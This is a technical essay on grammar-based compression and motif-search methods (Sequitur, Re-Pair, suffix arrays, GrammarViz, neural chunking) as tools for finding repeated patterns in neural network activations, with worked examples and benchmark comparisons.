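*RePair Grammars are the Smallest Grammars for Fibonacci Words* (2022) notes that the choice between tied pairs depends on the implementation. Two programs called Re-Pair can therefore give different rules for the same string. A sensible check is to break ties at random, run the program several times, and see which repeats keep appearing.

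Runs of one symbol are ambiguous, since aaa can be divided as aa followed by a or as a followed by aa. Sequitur also adds roughly one rule each time a run doubles in length, so a feature that stays off for 1,000 tokens produces about nine nested rules that all merely stand for "off". Collapsing the runs beforehand, as in numerosity reduction, avoids both problems.

#### A fixed number of merges

Byte-pair encoding (BPE) makes the same replacements as Re-Pair, but the user decides in advance how many to make. Most language models have token vocabularies built with BPE, so a token is often a product of these merges. Discrete sequence chunking, the procedure used on a small recurrent network in 2025, also builds longer units by merging neighbouring ones.

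In a search through activations, a limit on the number of merges keeps the list of rules short and leaves out the rarest pairs. But a low limit also favours short, common patterns. A long repeat that occurs only a few times needs many merges, and these come late because the program always merges the most frequent pair first.

Kozma and Voderholzer proved that BPE always shortens a string by at least a third as much as the best possible choice of the same number of merges. Baliga, Xie and Byju (2026) raised this to 39.1% in *Greedy Byte-Pair Encoding Achieves 0.391 of the Optimum, Past the One-Third Barrier*, and a later version reaches 43.2%, which matches BPE's performance on the worst strings known. These bounds apply to the number of symbols saved, so BPE can still miss a particular repeat, as aabaaaba shows.

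#### Memory

Sequitur uses memory in proportion to the size of its grammar, which Nevill-Manning and Witten call perhaps its greatest drawback. But it can process symbols as the network produces them, without storing the string separately. Ordinary Re-Pair needs the complete string and a table of pair counts.

Some variants of Re-Pair use less memory. *Space-Efficient Re-Pair Compression* (2016) presents one that needs n + √n machine words for a string of n symbols but runs somewhat slower. *Block Merging for Off-Line Compression* (Wan and Moffat, 2002) handles files of 500 MB or more by running Re-Pair on separate blocks and merging the results. Memory is unlikely to be the deciding factor for activations, though, because a string of ten million symbols, stored as four-byte integers, takes only 40 MB, far less than the activation vectors it was made from.

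### Finding the smallest grammar

If different programs give different grammars, it seems natural to ask for the smallest one. Charikar, Lehman and colleagues (2005), in *The Smallest Grammar Problem*, measure size by counting all the symbols on the right-hand sides. For "a rose is a rose is a rose", which has 26 characters with spaces, the smallest grammar has 14:

S → BBA, A → "a rose", B → A followed by " is ".

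Finding such a grammar is hard because the choices affect one another. Making a rule for one repeated substring can remove the benefit of making a rule for another. Chen points out that two useful substrings may overlap, or one may contain the other, and that the shorter substrings used to build each one also have to be chosen.

Charikar and colleagues prove that finding the smallest grammar is hard by translating a known hard problem, vertex cover, into strings. In a network of points joined by lines, the vertex cover problem is to find the smallest set of points that touches every line. For each line between two points u and v, the string contains #u#v#. A rule for #u# shortens the substrings of all lines that meet at u, and a rule for #v# does the same at v. The smallest grammar shortens every line's substring with as few of these rules as possible, so the points that have rules form the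 smallest set that touches every line.

Vertex cover is NP-complete, so a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for thousands of other problems for which none is known. Chen proves that the grammar problem remains NP-complete even when the string has only two different symbols. One of Chen's exact algorithms takes time proportional to about 1.87ⁿ for a string of n symbols, ignoring smaller factors. For 100 symbols, 1.87ⁿ is roughly 10²⁷. Another algorithm, which relies on a theorem from an OpenAI preprint, has a smaller upper bound on its worst-case time for long strings, but this bound still grows faster than any power of n.

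#### How close the fast programs get

Charikar and colleagues also show that no fast algorithm can guarantee a grammar within a factor of 8569/8568 of the smallest, unless P = NP. That factor is only about 0.01% above 1, so the result does not rule out good guarantees. Their best algorithm guarantees a factor of O(log(n/m*)), where m* is the size of the smallest grammar and n/m* is the best possible compression ratio. *A really simple approximation of smallest grammar* (2014) credits Rytter with reaching the same guarantee at about the same time, and gives a simpler algorithm for it.

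Sequitur and Re-Pair have much weaker guarantees. On some strings, Sequitur's grammar is larger than the smallest one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the cube root of n. For Re-Pair, Charikar and colleagues proved that this factor is at most O((n/log n)^(2/3)), and Bannai, Hirayama and colleagues showed in *The smallest grammar problem revisited* (2019) that it can grow at least as fast as log n/log log n. Nobody has closed the gap between these two bounds.

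These methods do much better on ordinary files than in these worst cases. *The Smallest Grammar Problem as Constituents Choice and Minimal Grammar Parsing* (Carrascosa, Coste and colleagues, 2011) compares several methods on a standard collection. One of them replaces the most frequent repeat first, as Re-Pair does, but can choose repeats longer than two symbols. The last column shows the results of the paper's own slow search, which adds and removes rules until it finds no further improvement. All sizes include one extra symbol per rule.

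| File | Length | Sequitur | Most frequent first | Slow search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English novel | 152,089 | 49,147 | 42,453 | 37,701 |
| C program | 11,150 | 4,108 | 3,765 | 3,311 |
| Spreadsheet | 1,029,744 | 174,585 | 167,076 | 166,704 |

Sequitur's grammar was 30% larger than the best one for the novel and 5% larger for the spreadsheet. That would be a modest loss for compression, but someone studying a network wants the grammar's structure. Carrascosa and colleagues warn that grammars only slightly different in size can have very different structures.

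### A description of one string

Nevill-Manning and Witten say that the grammar is not strictly a grammar, because it generates only its input and does not generalize. For example, the rule S → AA produces abcdbcabcdbc but not three copies of abcdbc, or the same string with one symbol changed. Checking whether a repeat also occurs in new texts requires converting those texts to symbols in the same way and searching for the expanded rule. Nevill-Manning's thesis treats generalization as a separate step, with its own methods for inferring loops and branches.

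The nesting of the rules also doesn't show that the network builds its computation in the same way. The string in the first example has another grammar of eight symbols, S → AA, A → abcdbc, with no inner rule. Sequitur adds B because, under its first constraint, bc can't appear twice, but the extra rule doesn't make the grammar shorter. Carrascosa and colleagues give a simpler example, a string that repeats aba. Each copy can be written as a followed by a rule for ba, or as a rule for ab followed by a. Both are equally short, so the string gives no reason to treat either ab or ba as a unit.

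This happens in real files too. For the novel, Carrascosa and colleagues fixed the set of substrings that had rules and counted about 8 × 10⁹³⁶ different ways to write an equally small grammar with them. But at the top level, 89% of the positions in the novel belonged to the same rule in every grammar. Longer rules also tended to be more stable. In a DNA sequence, random pairs of grammars agreed on about 67% of all the stretches that rules covered, and on more than 99% of those longer than eight symbols, although few were that long.

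It therefore seems reasonable to take a long rule more seriously than the short rules inside it. But even a long, stable rule describes only the symbols, and different computations can produce the same symbols.

### Listing every repeat with a suffix array

A suffix array finds exact repeats without building a grammar. A suffix is the part of the string from some position to the end, so a string of 12 symbols has 12 suffixes. The program sorts them alphabetically and stores their starting positions. Suffixes that begin with the same symbols end up next to each other, so comparing neighbours reveals every repeat. This is the result for the damaged string, abcdbcabedbc.

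| Start | Suffix | Beginning shared with the next suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | abcdbcabedbc | ab |
| 7 | abedbc | none |
| 11 | bc | bc |
| 5 | bcabedbc | bc |
| 2 | bcdbcabedbc | b |
| 8 | bedbc | none |
| 12 | c | c |
| 6 | cabedbc | c |
| 3 | cdbcabedbc | none |
| 10 | dbc | dbc |
| 4 | dbcabedbc | none |
| 9 | edbc | |

The array shows that ab occurs at positions 1 and 7, a repeat that Sequitur's grammar didn't show. It also shows all three occurrences of bc and both of dbc. For aabaaaba, it would show aaba at positions 1 and 5. The result doesn't depend on reading order or how ties are broken, and good programs build the array in linear time.

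The drawback is the number of repeats. Carrascosa and colleagues counted 220,204 different repeated substrings in the novel, while their grammar for it used only 2,749. Another file in the collection, with 513,216 symbols, had 99.9 million. Most of these substrings come from long repeats, because every substring of a repeat also repeats. A single repeat of 1,000 symbols contains up to 499,500 different substrings of two or more symbols.

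Keeping only maximal repeats shortens the list a lot. A repeat is maximal if extending it by one symbol in either direction would lose at least one of its occurrences. In the table, db is not maximal because c follows it both times, so the shorter list includes dbc but not db. A string of n symbols has fewer than n maximal repeats.

The suffix array is better for counting occurrences and for comparing the real string with surrogate strings, because it finds every occurrence. The grammar's nested rules are more useful for reading the string. They divide it into parts that don't overlap, so a solution of several hundred symbols may shrink to a line of ten or twenty. They also show when a short pattern, such as a calculation followed by a check, occurs inside several longer ones. Both programs run quickly on the same string, so one can look for interesting patterns in the grammar and then use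 the suffix array to find everywhere they occur.

### Searching many documents

Most searches will use many documents, and joining their strings end to end creates false repeats. Suppose one document gives bcbc and the next gives abcabd. Joined, they make bcbcabcabd. Sequitur makes a rule for bca, which seems to occur twice, but its first occurrence begins in one document and ends in the other.

The remedy is to put a different separator symbol after each document. Each separator then occurs only once, so no repeat can contain one. Using the same separator throughout isn't enough, because if many documents end in c and begin with a, the substring c|a will recur and the program will make a rule for it.

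Unique separators don't change which rules are best inside the documents. Baliga, Xie and Byju prove this in *Pair-Merge Tokenisation Is Hard to Approximate on Binary Strings and Strongly NP-Hard* (2026), for grammars in which every rule has two symbols. For N different documents of at least two symbols each, the smallest grammar for the joined string needs exactly 2N − 1 more rules than the smallest set of rules for the documents alone. The extra rules only join the documents and separators together. A thousand documents need a thousand separators, which a program that reads integers can handle but one that accepts only single-byte characters can't.

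Sequitur's result can still depend on the order of the documents. Given abcabd and then bcbc, it makes rules for ab and bc, and uses the bc rule twice. If bcbc comes first, it makes only the bc rule and uses it three times. It helps to run Sequitur on a few shuffled orders of the collection and keep the rules that appear in most runs.

### Allowing near-misses

There are two main ways to recover a repeat that one wrong symbol has broken. The first is to merge similar symbols before the search. If c and e are clusters whose centroids lie close together, replacing e with c turns abcdbcabedbc back into abcdbcabcdbc, and Sequitur finds the whole repeat again. With SAX, one would merge neighbouring letters.

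Merging can combine symbols that should stay separate. If c is close to e and e is close to f, merging each close pair puts c and f together, even if they are far apart. Requiring every pair of symbols in a merged group to be close is safer. The merge also applies everywhere in the string, including places where the difference between c and e matters.

The second way is to allow gaps. The two halves of the damaged string both fit the pattern ab?dbc, where ? stands for any one symbol. Exact repeats are good starting points for finding such patterns, because two stretches of L symbols that differ at k places must share an unbroken run of at least (L − k)/(k + 1) symbols, rounded up. For example, two stretches of 20 symbols with one difference share a run of at least ten, which a suffix array will find.

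The program can then join runs that repeat at the same distance. In the example, the copies of ab start at positions 1 and 7, and the copies of dbc start at 4 and 10. The copies in each pair are six steps apart, so the two repeats belong to one longer pattern with a gap in the middle. If the network took an extra step in the gap the second time, the distances would differ by one, and the program would also have to allow for that.

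If each symbol has a 90% chance of coming out the same, allowing one mismatch raises the share of six-symbol repeats that the search can find from 53% to 89%, and the share of 20-symbol repeats from 12% to 39%. But it also makes false matches more common. With 12 equally likely symbols, allowing one mismatch makes two unrelated six-symbol stretches 67 times as likely to match, while merging a single pair of symbols makes them only about 2.5 times as likely to match. If most errors are confusions between the same two or three clusters, merging those clusters is much better. If the errors could be anywhere, only allowing a mismatch will help, and the search then has to allow one in the surrogate strings too.

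## From grammar rules back to stretches of activation

A rule such as R → abc describes only letters, so to learn about the network, the analyst has to find the tokens behind each occurrence and check that the activations there are similar. GrammarViz does this for time series, and most of its method carries over to activations. Senin, Lin and colleagues describe the interactive version in *GrammarViz 2.0*, and version 3.0 added Re-Pair and a way to shorten the list of rules.

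### From a rule to start and end positions

GrammarViz stores the offset of every SAX word, which is the position in the series where the word's window begins. Senin, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Time series anomaly discovery with grammar-based compression*, give this example, with the offsets as subscripts:

aac₁ aac₂ abc₃ abb₄ acd₅ aac₆ aac₇ aac₈ abc₉

Numerosity reduction keeps the first word of each run:

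aac₁ abc₃ abb₄ acd₅ aac₆ abc₉

Sequitur then makes the rule R1 → aac abc. Its two words have offsets 1 and 3 in the first occurrence, and 6 and 9 in the second. Each word stands for a whole window, so an occurrence runs from the start of its first window to the end of its last. If the first offset is p, the last is q and the window holds n values, the occurrence covers positions p to q + n − 1. With a window of three values, R1 covers positions 1 to 5 and 6 to 11.

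The two occurrences differ in length because aac lasted for two windows the first time and three the second. If the program had kept every word, the sequences would have been aac aac abc and aac aac aac abc, and no single rule could have covered both in full.

A rule contains at least two words with different offsets, so its occurrences are always longer than the window. Finding a five-token pattern therefore requires a window of four tokens or fewer.

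Cluster codes are simpler, because each symbol stands for one token. Suppose fourteen tokens have the codes aaabbccdabbbbc. Collapsing the runs gives a₁ b₄ c₆ d₈ a₉ b₁₀ c₁₄, and Sequitur makes the rule R → abc. With n = 1, the formula ends the first occurrence at token 6, although c continues to token 7. It is better to end each occurrence just before the offset of the symbol that follows it, which gives tokens 1 to 7 and 9 to 14.

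A nested rule can occur more often in the string than it appears in the grammar. In the grammar S → AA, A → aBdB, B → bc from the first Sequitur example, B appears only twice on the right-hand sides. But A occurs twice, so B occurs four times in the string, at symbols 2 to 3, 5 to 6, 8 to 9 and 11 to 12.

### Choosing which rules to examine

A grammar can have thousands of rules, so GrammarViz 2.0 lists them in a table that the user can sort by frequency. For the selected rule, it marks the occurrences on the series and draws them on top of one another in a separate panel, where a bad match is easy to see.

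Sorting by frequency puts short rules first, because a rule nested inside another is at least as frequent as the outer one. Sorting by length favours long rules, which may occur only twice. A reasonable compromise is to sort by coverage, the number of steps that lie inside at least one occurrence. However, a rule of five tokens with 40 occurrences covers 200 tokens, the same as a rule of 100 tokens with two occurrences, so coverage is only useful alongside the number of occurrences.

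Many rules also cover much the same stretches. GrammarViz 3.0 looks for a small set of rules that covers as much of the series as the full grammar does:

1. Select the rule that adds the most steps not yet covered.
2. Drop any previously selected rule that has become redundant because the others cover all its steps.
3. Repeat until the selected rules cover the whole series or no remaining rule adds anything.

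Suppose the window is four tokens long and three rules cover these tokens:

| Rule | First occurrence | Second occurrence |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1 to 5 | 26 to 30 |
| Q | 3 to 8 | 23 to 28 |
| R | 6 to 10 | 21 to 25 |

The program selects Q first, because it covers twelve tokens and the others cover ten. P and R then add four tokens each. Once both are in the selection, every token of Q lies in P or R, so the program drops Q. (The stretches overlap because neighbouring words come from overlapping windows.)

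Finding the smallest such set is NP-hard, so this procedure only approximates it. It also removes rules for a reason mostly unrelated to how interesting they are. Q repeats just as P does, and someone studying a network might care more about Q. The short list is a good place to start reading, but it shouldn't replace the full list.

#### Trivial matches

In almost any series, the best match for a stretch is the same stretch shifted by one step, as Guerrini, Germain and colleagues (2025) note in *Time Series Motif Discovery*. Such trivial matches are not evidence of repetition. Collapsing runs removes most, but not all, of them. For example, with a window of six values instead of three, the two occurrences of R1 cover positions 1 to 8 and 6 to 14, and share three positions.

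Senin and colleagues accept a match only if the two starting points are at least one full stretch apart. The two occurrences of R1 fail this test because they start five positions apart and the first is eight positions long. *MotiPlus and MotiSet*, by Feremans, Schäfer and Meert, allows two stretches to share up to half their values by default.

When a rule has many overlapping occurrences, one can sort them by end position and keep each one that starts after the last kept occurrence ends. This keeps as many non-overlapping occurrences as possible. If only one remains, the rule doesn't describe a repeat.

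### Checking candidates against the original values

Stretches with the same letters can still have very different activations, so it is best to treat each rule as a list of candidates and measure the distances between them. This takes little time because two hundred rules with ten occurrences each, for example, give only 9,000 pairs, far fewer than a direct search has to compare.

A second algorithm from Senin and colleagues, RRA (Rare Rule Anomaly), relies on occurrences of the same rule usually being similar. It looks for the most unusual stretch, the one farthest from its nearest match. It compares each candidate with other occurrences of the same rule first, and drops the candidate as soon as it finds a match close enough to rule it out. On a year of electricity readings from a Dutch research facility, RRA needed 327,950 distance calculations, compared with 6.2 million for an earlier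 method that also used SAX and 1.13 billion for an exhaustive search. Some of the reduction comes from testing the rarest rules first, but the reduction would be hard to explain if occurrences of the same rule were often very different.

Euclidean distance grows with length, so RRA divides it by the number of steps to compare rules of different lengths. Suppose two stretches differ by 1 at every step. Their distance is 2 over four steps and 10 over 100 steps. Dividing by the length gives 0.5 and 0.1, which makes the longer pair look five times closer. Dividing by the square root of the length gives 1 in both cases, which is fairer for ranking repeats.

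Occurrences of the same rule can also differ in length, so their steps don't line up. A simple solution is to average the activations within each collapsed run and compare the occurrences run by run, since both go through the same runs in the same order. In the fourteen-token example, one can compare the average activation over tokens 1 to 3 with the activation at token 9, the average over tokens 4 and 5 with the average over tokens 10 to 13, and the average over tokens 6 and 7 with the activation at token 14. The standard alternative is dynamic time warping, which can match one step in a stretch to several steps in the other and keeps the variation within each run.

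The next step is to decide which occurrences of a motif to keep. Feremans and colleagues track the motif's extent, the largest distance between any two of its occurrences, as they add occurrences. Suppose the tightest groups of two, three, four and five occurrences have extents of 1.0, 1.2, 1.3 and 2.8. Going from four to five adds 1.5, which is 15 times the previous increase of 0.1, so the fifth occurrence probably doesn't belong.

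They also test whether a motif is really two motifs. If four occurrences have an extent of 3.0 but split into two pairs with extents of 0.5 and 0.7, the test rejects the motif because the pairs together have a smaller extent than the whole. Both tests would work equally well on the occurrences of a grammar rule. If a rule fails the second test, that suggests the symbols are too coarse, since different activations have received the same letters.

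Measuring distances can also add occurrences. The analyst can take the most central occurrence of a rule and search the rest of the series for stretches close to it. This finds repeats the grammar missed because one symbol differed.

### Stretches that no rule covers

A grammar also shows where nothing repeats. Start with a count of zero at every step, go through all rules except S, and add one to each step that an occurrence covers. Senin and colleagues call the result the rule-density curve. For the string abcdbceabcdbc, Sequitur produces S → AeA, A → aBdB, B → bc, and the counts are

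1 2 2 1 2 2 0 1 2 2 1 2 2.

The zero is at e, the only symbol outside every rule.

Senin and colleagues use low points in this curve to find anomalies. In a recorded heartbeat, the density fell sharply over positions 462 to 484, exactly where an expert had marked an irregularity. In a week of GPS positions from one person's commute, the density fell to zero at a detour that the researchers had planted. RRA missed the detour and picked out a section where the GPS signal had partly failed.

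The curve is less useful for ranking. In the electricity data, it found the most unusual week but couldn't clearly separate the next ones, whereas RRA found three weeks interrupted by public holidays. The curve is also more sensitive to the SAX settings. It found the irregularity in the heartbeat recording with 1,460 combinations of settings, compared with 7,100 for RRA.

A stretch of activations with no rules could mean that the network did something there that it did nowhere else, that the text was unusual, or that the symbols kept changing because the vectors lay near a cluster border. Two quick checks are to compute the same curve for the tokens and to count how often the symbol changes in that stretch. With sliding windows, the first and last tokens of a document also tend to have low counts because fewer windows include them. Zero counts are easier to interpret than the heights of the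 curve, which depend on how many levels of rules the program built.

### What changes for activations

GrammarViz works on one series of numbers, but a layer produces a vector at every token. The GPS data has two coordinates, so Senin and colleagues divided the map into cells and replaced each position with its cell number. They numbered the cells along a Hilbert curve, a path that visits every cell and moves only between neighbours. This can't work for a layer with 2,048 coordinates, because almost every vector would have a cell to itself, as with the joint symbols for many units.

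Cluster codes do the same job with a manageable number of symbols. The later steps (inducing the grammar, finding positions, pruning and computing the density) need only symbols and offsets, so they work without SAX.

A collection of documents also needs more bookkeeping than a single recording:

- Each symbol needs a document number as well as its first and last token. No window may cross from one document into the next.
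- The table of rules should show how many documents contain each rule. Forty occurrences in one document may come from a single repetitive passage, while one occurrence in each of forty documents suggests something more general.
- A language model uses the vector at one token to predict the next, so the analyst should read at least one token past the end of each occurrence.

Storage can become a problem. At two bytes per number, the vectors from one layer with 2,048 coordinates take 41 GB for ten million tokens. One can instead store only the symbols and offsets, then rerun the model on documents where interesting rules occur. Each run has to start at the beginning of the document, because the vectors depend on earlier tokens.

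Recording the software version also helps. The R package jmotif, which includes RRA, changed how it normalizes data in release 1.3.0, so SAX words near a breakpoint can differ from those of earlier releases.

#### Distances between vectors

For two stretches of m tokens with vectors xₜ and yₜ, the natural distance is

D = √((1/m) · Σ ‖xₜ − yₜ‖²),

where the sum runs over the m tokens. This already includes the correction for length. The vectors need the same centring and scaling as in the clustering step. For a comparison of directions alone, one can average the cosine similarities instead.

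Randomly chosen stretches are a weak baseline for testing whether a rule's occurrences are similar. Tokens with the same cluster code are close because the clustering grouped them that way, so occurrences of a rule will nearly always be closer to one another than random stretches are. A better baseline is an artificial stretch with the same codes, assembled from unrelated tokens. For the rule abc, one takes an a from one document, a b from another and a c from a third. If real occurrences are clearly closer to one another than to these artificial stretches, they share more than their sequence of codes.

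### Performance on data with known motifs

Several groups have tested GrammarViz on data where the true motifs are known. The data consists of artificial curves and recordings of heartbeats, body movements, electricity use and similar signals, but none of it comes from a neural network. The usual score is F1, which combines precision (the share of reported occurrences that are real) with recall (the share of real occurrences that the method finds). A perfect score is 1.

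Guerrini and colleagues compared 11 algorithms on 569 series from eight datasets. The table lists GrammarViz alongside the most accurate method for each dataset, with average times per series.

| Data | GrammarViz: F1 | Time | Best method: F1 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm movements | 0.01 | 0.3 s | MDL-Clust: 0.66 | 555 s |
| Heartbeats, some irregular | 0.00 | 0.4 s | SetFinder: 0.55 | 14 s |
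| Normal heartbeats | 0.00 | 0.4 s | SetFinder: 0.77 | 12 s |
| Pulse while running | 0.00 | 0.4 s | SetFinder: 0.69 | 23 s |
| Surgical robot, surgeon's side | 0.10 | 0.3 s | LoCoMotif: 0.33 | 318 s |
| Surgical robot, patient's side | 0.10 | 0.3 s | LoCoMotif: 0.33 | 189 s |
| Household electricity | 0.00 | 63 s | A-PEPA: 0.16 | 1,310 s |
| Sign language | 0.10 | 5 s | A-PEPA: 0.20 | 900 s |

GrammarViz was the fastest method on every dataset, though it runs in Java and the others run in Python. Its accuracy was close to zero, even on normal heartbeats, which are among the most regular real data.

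When Guerrini and colleagues tested the method on artificial curves, its accuracy fell sharply if they added noise or a wandering baseline. It also fell when one motif was much more common than another, and when occurrences differed even slightly in length, although collapsing runs is supposed to handle those differences. The number of different motifs and the number of occurrences had little effect.

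The settings probably explain part of the poor result. Guerrini and colleagues set the window to the average length of the true motifs. Every occurrence of a rule is longer than the window, and one whose first and last words are more than one window apart is more than twice as long as a typical motif. A reported occurrence counts as correct only if more than half of it overlaps a true motif, so one this long would usually fail even when it contains the motif.

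In *Quantitative Evaluation of Motif Sets in Time Series*, Van Wesenbeeck, Yurtman and colleagues (2024) tuned GrammarViz's window, word length and alphabet on separate validation data, and it did much better. They built 14 datasets by joining short recordings of known types. LoCoMotif came first on almost all of them. GrammarViz with Re-Pair was in the next group, with an average rank of about 3.5 out of 11. With Sequitur, GrammarViz had fairly good precision but found fewer of the real occurrences, which fits the fact that Sequitur tends to miss occurrences because of the order in which it reads the string.

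This test partly favored GrammarViz because it didn't penalize extra motifs. Feremans and colleagues added a penalty in 2025, when they tested their own methods on five of these datasets and a mixture. GrammarViz had an average F1 of 0.234, compared with 0.565 for LoCoMotif and 0.586 for their best method, MotiSet. MotiSet compares thousands of possible sets of motifs and favors those whose occurrences are close to one another and far from everything else. It took about 30 minutes per dataset, while GrammarViz took less than two. The comparison somewhat favored MotiSet, which was given the true motif length and the maximum number of motifs. GrammarViz has no setting for the number of motifs and reported far too many, so better pruning might have narrowed the gap.

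#### What the grammar adds

These comparisons test whole programs, so they can't show whether the grammar itself helps. In *Towards Better Motif Detection*, Fodil, Olivier and Tranouez tested four ways of making symbols, each with and without Sequitur: SAX, 1d-SAX, fABBA and their own UniformSAX. fABBA approximates the curve with straight pieces and clusters them by length and rise. UniformSAX scales the whole series to run from 0 to 1 and cuts that range into equal intervals, so it preserves differences in level that SAX removes from each window.

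Sequitur didn't help SAX find a single motif of fixed length. SAX's average F1 over 18 datasets was 0.87 without Sequitur and 0.84 with it. fABBA improved from 0.49 to 0.70 but still scored below SAX. Sequitur did help SAX, 1d-SAX and UniformSAX on three artificial datasets with two motifs of different lengths. When a match required 90% overlap, all three methods scored 0.50 without Sequitur, because no single window suited both motifs and they found only one. With Sequitur, they scored between 0.79 and 1.00.

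The absolute scores are too optimistic. Fodil and colleagues tuned and scored each method on the same dataset, and they counted only the best candidate for each true motif. They also planted the motifs in random signals, which can make them easy to find. On a similar test, Van Wesenbeeck and colleagues scored 0.98 with a program that removed the stretches that looked like a random walk and reported the rest as motifs, without comparing any two stretches. But the same conditions applied with and without Sequitur, so the improvement for motifs of different lengths is still informative.

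Fodil and colleagues also searched new series for the symbols of learned motifs, using UniformSAX with the same settings. F1 ranged from 0.75 to 1.00 across six motifs. One could do the same with a rule from a network by searching for its expanded symbols in documents not used to build the grammar. UniformSAX seems sensible for single units whose activation level matters, but not for sparse features, because most of their values would fall into the lowest interval.

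These results support using a grammar as a fast first filter, followed by distance checks, but give little reason to trust its rules as a finished list of motifs. The sensitivity to noise is especially worrying for activations because the clusters of raw hidden states were so unsteady.

### Very long series

Guerrini and colleagues lengthened an artificial series to a million values, and GrammarViz was one of the two methods that scaled best. LoCoMotif crashed at 150,000 values, and SetFinder reached the time limit at 200,000.

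Yifeng Gao and Jessica Lin have taken grammar-based search further. *Mining Variable-Length Motifs in Large-Scale Time Series Data* (2021), a dissertation, describes three programs for different situations:

- DP-Sequitur searches series of more than 100 million values, for motifs that don't differ much in length.
- HIME searches series of millions of values for motifs with a wide range of lengths.
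- CHIME searches several series at once for motifs that appear in only some of them.

All three are approximate, so they may miss motifs that an exact search would find, but they avoid repeating the search for every length. *Efficient Discovery of Variable-length Time Series Motifs with Large Length Range* notes that repeating the search can take hours or days when the range of lengths is wide. HIME seems the best match for a single unit in a language model, where one pattern might last five tokens and another several hundred. CHIME is closer to what a whole layer requires, but tracking 2,048 units would be a much larger task than tracking a handful of sensors.

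For cluster codes, the search is unlikely to be the slowest part, since the model first has to process all the text.

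## A complete run on a small recurrent network

Discrete sequence chunking is the closest published example of the whole procedure on a neural network. Wu, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used it in *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking* to test their "reflection hypothesis", the idea that a well-trained network's activations repeat where its training data repeats. They used tiny recurrent networks and artificial sequences, so they knew in advance which repeats the search should find.

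### The network and its data

The network reads one letter at a time and predicts the next. In the main example, the word ABCD alternates with runs of 1 to 20 Es. Each of A, B, C and D therefore has only one possible successor, so the next letter is uncertain only after an E.

The network has 12 hidden units, and their values make up its hidden state h. When the letter x arrives, the state changes according to

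hₙ = W[xₙ, hₙ₋₁] + b,

where the brackets join the letter's code to the previous state, and training sets the weights W and b. A second layer predicts the next letter from xₙ and hₙ. Training took 160 rounds of 200 letters each.

Wu and colleagues clustered each neuron's values separately into five groups, numbered 0 to 4. They then represented each network state as one symbol, a 12-digit string made of the 12 neurons' group numbers. The digits are only labels, so groups 3 and 4 are not necessarily closer together than groups 0 and 4.

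### Sixteen states for five letters

Wu and colleagues print a sample look-up table that pairs each state with the letter the network was reading at the time. The last column, added here, counts the digits that differ from the row above.

| State | Letter | Digits changed |
|---|---|---|
| 021340200433 | E | |
| 004042212403 | E | 7 |
| 032340212204 | E | 6 |
| 032410212204 | E | 2 |
| 032010212204 | E | 1 |
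| 221103343111 | A | 12 |
| 213211131132 | B | 10 |
| 144304324321 | C | 12 |
| 040322404444 | D | 9 |
| 300000000020 | E | 10 |
| 340432012022 | E | 7 |
| 440332412200 | E | 6 |
| 400040312200 | E | 5 |
| 402040312202 | E | 2 |
| 002040312202 | E | 1 |
| 032010212202 | E | 3 |

A, B, C and D have one state each, and E has twelve. Wu and colleagues presume that the network creates extra states to distinguish Es in different contexts. But the rows seem to be in order of first appearance, which suggests a simpler explanation. The network starts with all units at zero, so the first five rows would show it settling at the beginning of the sequence, and the last seven would show it settling again after D. While the input stays at E, the formula multiplies the gap between the state and its resting point by the same matrix at every step. If the gap shrinks, digits keep changing until every neuron's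 activation has crossed its last cluster border.

Counting the Es would help the network a little, because A becomes more likely as a run goes on. If the table comes from the data with runs of 1 to 20 Es, the chance that A comes next is 5% after one E, 7% after seven and 50% after nineteen. A count would be most useful late in a run, but the state names apparently distinguish only the first few Es, where the chance hardly changes. Most of the twelve E states therefore look like a side effect of settling.

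### What 244 million possible names do to exact matching

With five groups for each of 12 neurons, there are 5¹², or about 244 million, possible names. Only 16 appear in the table because the data is repetitive. Each of A, B, C and D always has the same name in the table, so ABCD always produces the same four symbols, and exact matching finds it every time.

Exact matching is fragile because it treats the E states 032010212204 and 032010212202 as different symbols, even though they agree on 11 of 12 neurons. Three pairs of E states differ in only one digit, and merging each pair would reduce the twelve E states to nine. As with joint SAX symbols for many units, small errors add up. If each digit independently came out the same 95% of the time, four 12-digit names in a row would match only 9% of the time.

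Researchers who extract automata from recurrent networks met this problem much earlier. *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) describes a 1992 method that also divides each hidden unit's range into levels, and notes that the number of possible clusters grows exponentially with the number of units. Later programs reduced this problem by clustering whole vectors, for example with k-means. They assume that the hidden states of a trained network tend to form groups that correspond to the states of the smallest automaton for its task, an assumption that *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) calls the clustering hypothesis.

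Extraction programs also have a final stage that merges states with the same possible continuations, even if their activations differ. Discrete sequence chunking lacks this stage. Every E in this data can be followed by E or A (ignoring the limit of 20), so merging would combine all twelve E states and leave five states in total. This stage would be a sensible addition to discrete sequence chunking, at least where the possible continuations are known.

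### Merging states into chunks

The next stage finds sequences of states that recur, which Wu and colleagues call chunks. It resembles byte-pair encoding but can make several merges in each round:

1. Start a dictionary with all the different states, and mark the most frequent one as the null state.
2. Count all adjacent pairs and take the most common ones.
3. Join each of these pairs into a new chunk if its count reaches a set threshold and neither member is the null state.
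4. Divide the whole sequence again using the enlarged dictionary, and return to step 2.

Suppose a, b, c and d stand for the states at A, B, C and D, n for the resting state during a run of Es, and x for the first state after D. To keep the example short, let the network settle after one step:

nnabcdxnnabcdxn.

The resting state n is the most frequent, so it becomes the null state. The pairs nn, na and xn each occur twice, as ab does, but the rule excludes them. Merging the remaining pairs eventually gives the chunk abcdx, and the sequence becomes nnZnnZn, where Z stands for the chunk.

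Without the null rule, the program would also build chunks for runs of Es, much as Sequitur builds nested rules for a feature that stays off. The null rule works well here because E is background. In ordinary text, the most frequent state might correspond to a comma, and the null rule would then split any pattern containing that state.

The chunk also extends beyond the word to include x, the state at the first E after D, because x always follows d and isn't the null state. With the longer settling in the look-up table, ABCD followed by two Es could give a different chunk from ABCD followed by five Es, so a single word in the data can have several entries in the dictionary.

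### Trained and untrained networks

The look-up table identified the current letter correctly at every step of the test data. Always answering E would be right about 72% of the time with runs of 1 to 20 Es. This result is a useful check that the symbols preserve the input, but it is a weak test of whether they describe a computation, because the network calculates each state directly from the current letter.

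The comparison with untrained networks is more informative. Wu and colleagues generated sequences from three overlapping words, AB, ABCD and CDAB, surrounded by Es. They applied the method to trained networks and to networks with random weights, over 10 independent runs.

- The trained networks had more different states.
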